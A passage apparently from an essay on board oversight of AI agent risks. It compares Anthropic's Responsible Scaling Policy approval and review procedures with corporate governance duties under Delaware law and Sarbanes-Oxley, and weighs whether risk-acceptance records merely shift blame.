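AI developers must make this kind of decision about much larger risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is among the most detailed public examples. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the threats, the evidence about Anthropic's models, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

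The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

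This is the reverse of the payments company's arrangement, in which the board decides first. Anthropic's procedure lets executives act quickly, but a board that learns of a decision afterwards can only try to reverse it. The extra approval does apply where it is most needed, when the argument is that others are doing it too, which could justify almost anything. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports also let Anthropic describe the risk from the whole industry as unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. An ordinary company could not reasonably tell its suppliers that its agent is acceptable because its competitors' agents are just as bad.

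Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may come after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

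Some of the policy's smaller rules would suit any company. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can notice if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Roughly once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

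*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it chooses. A board's record should likewise state that accepting a risk permits the company to run the agent but never obliges it to.

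Anthropic's rules on who approves what are more specific than OpenAI's published account, which leaves open when its board-level committee will examine a decision.

### What the law and supervisors expect of directors

Directors' duties vary by country. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Courts trace this duty to the Caremark case of 1996. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

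Such claims rarely succeed, because the shareholder has to show bad faith rather than poor judgement. For a company whose agent spends €3 million a day, a record of the board's decision would help to show that the directors had a system and used it. The record could also count against them if it listed an unrepaired finding and they let the deadline pass without asking about it, because it would be written evidence that they had been warned.

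Financial supervisors have so far given boards little help with AI agents specifically, and the April 2026 guidance for American banks excludes agents. Boards therefore have to adapt rules written for other purposes.

One such rule, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires managers of American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at many of these companies an independent auditor must verify the result. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that securities rules could require similar oversight and audits of AI developers' most important safety controls, though it concedes that no regulatory framework is foolproof. An American public company that used the payments agent would probably have to include it in its Sarbanes-Oxley assessment, because the agent's payments affect the accounts. That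 assessment would still be too narrow, because a company can lose money to a wrong payment and still report the payment accurately.

### Whether such records only shift blame

Critics can argue that a risk acceptance mainly settles in advance who will take the blame. After a loss, managers can point to the board's signature, and directors can point to the reviewers. Neither helps the supplier who lost money. Knight's misworded certificate suggests that people may sign such documents without reading them closely.

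A related objection is that the organisation can rewrite its own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and so everything depends on trust. The previous version had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. A company's board could weaken its conditions in the same way, and people who relied on the old ones might not find out.

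The best argument for keeping a record is that it can bring out facts that would otherwise stay hidden. thezvi doubted the value of Anthropic's risk reports until he read the one from August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that it disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal, though he adds that his favourable view assumes Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. His reaction is evidence that reports can make a developer more open, but it does not show that they prevent harm. There also seems to be no study of whether companies that keep such records lose less money.

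The objection is strongest against records that have no practical effect. The weak version in the table would not change how the agent works, so it would be useful only in an argument after a loss. The completed version does limit the agent, because the gateway enforces the expiry date, the hourly cap and the working hours. Writing down the loss calculation also led the invented board to require a midday check, without which a fault could have cost €4 million.

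A company can check whether its board's approval has become a formality. If the board has approved every request for two years without adding a condition or shortening an approval period, the directors are probably not examining the requests. Internal audit can report the number of refusals, added conditions and shortened periods each year. It can also ask a few directors, without warning, to name the worst credible loss for an agent they approved.

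A record can shift blame fairly. Without one, an engineer who warned about a fault may be blamed for it because nobody can prove that the directors knew. Attaching the warning to the board's decision keeps responsibility with the directors, who had the authority to refuse the risk.
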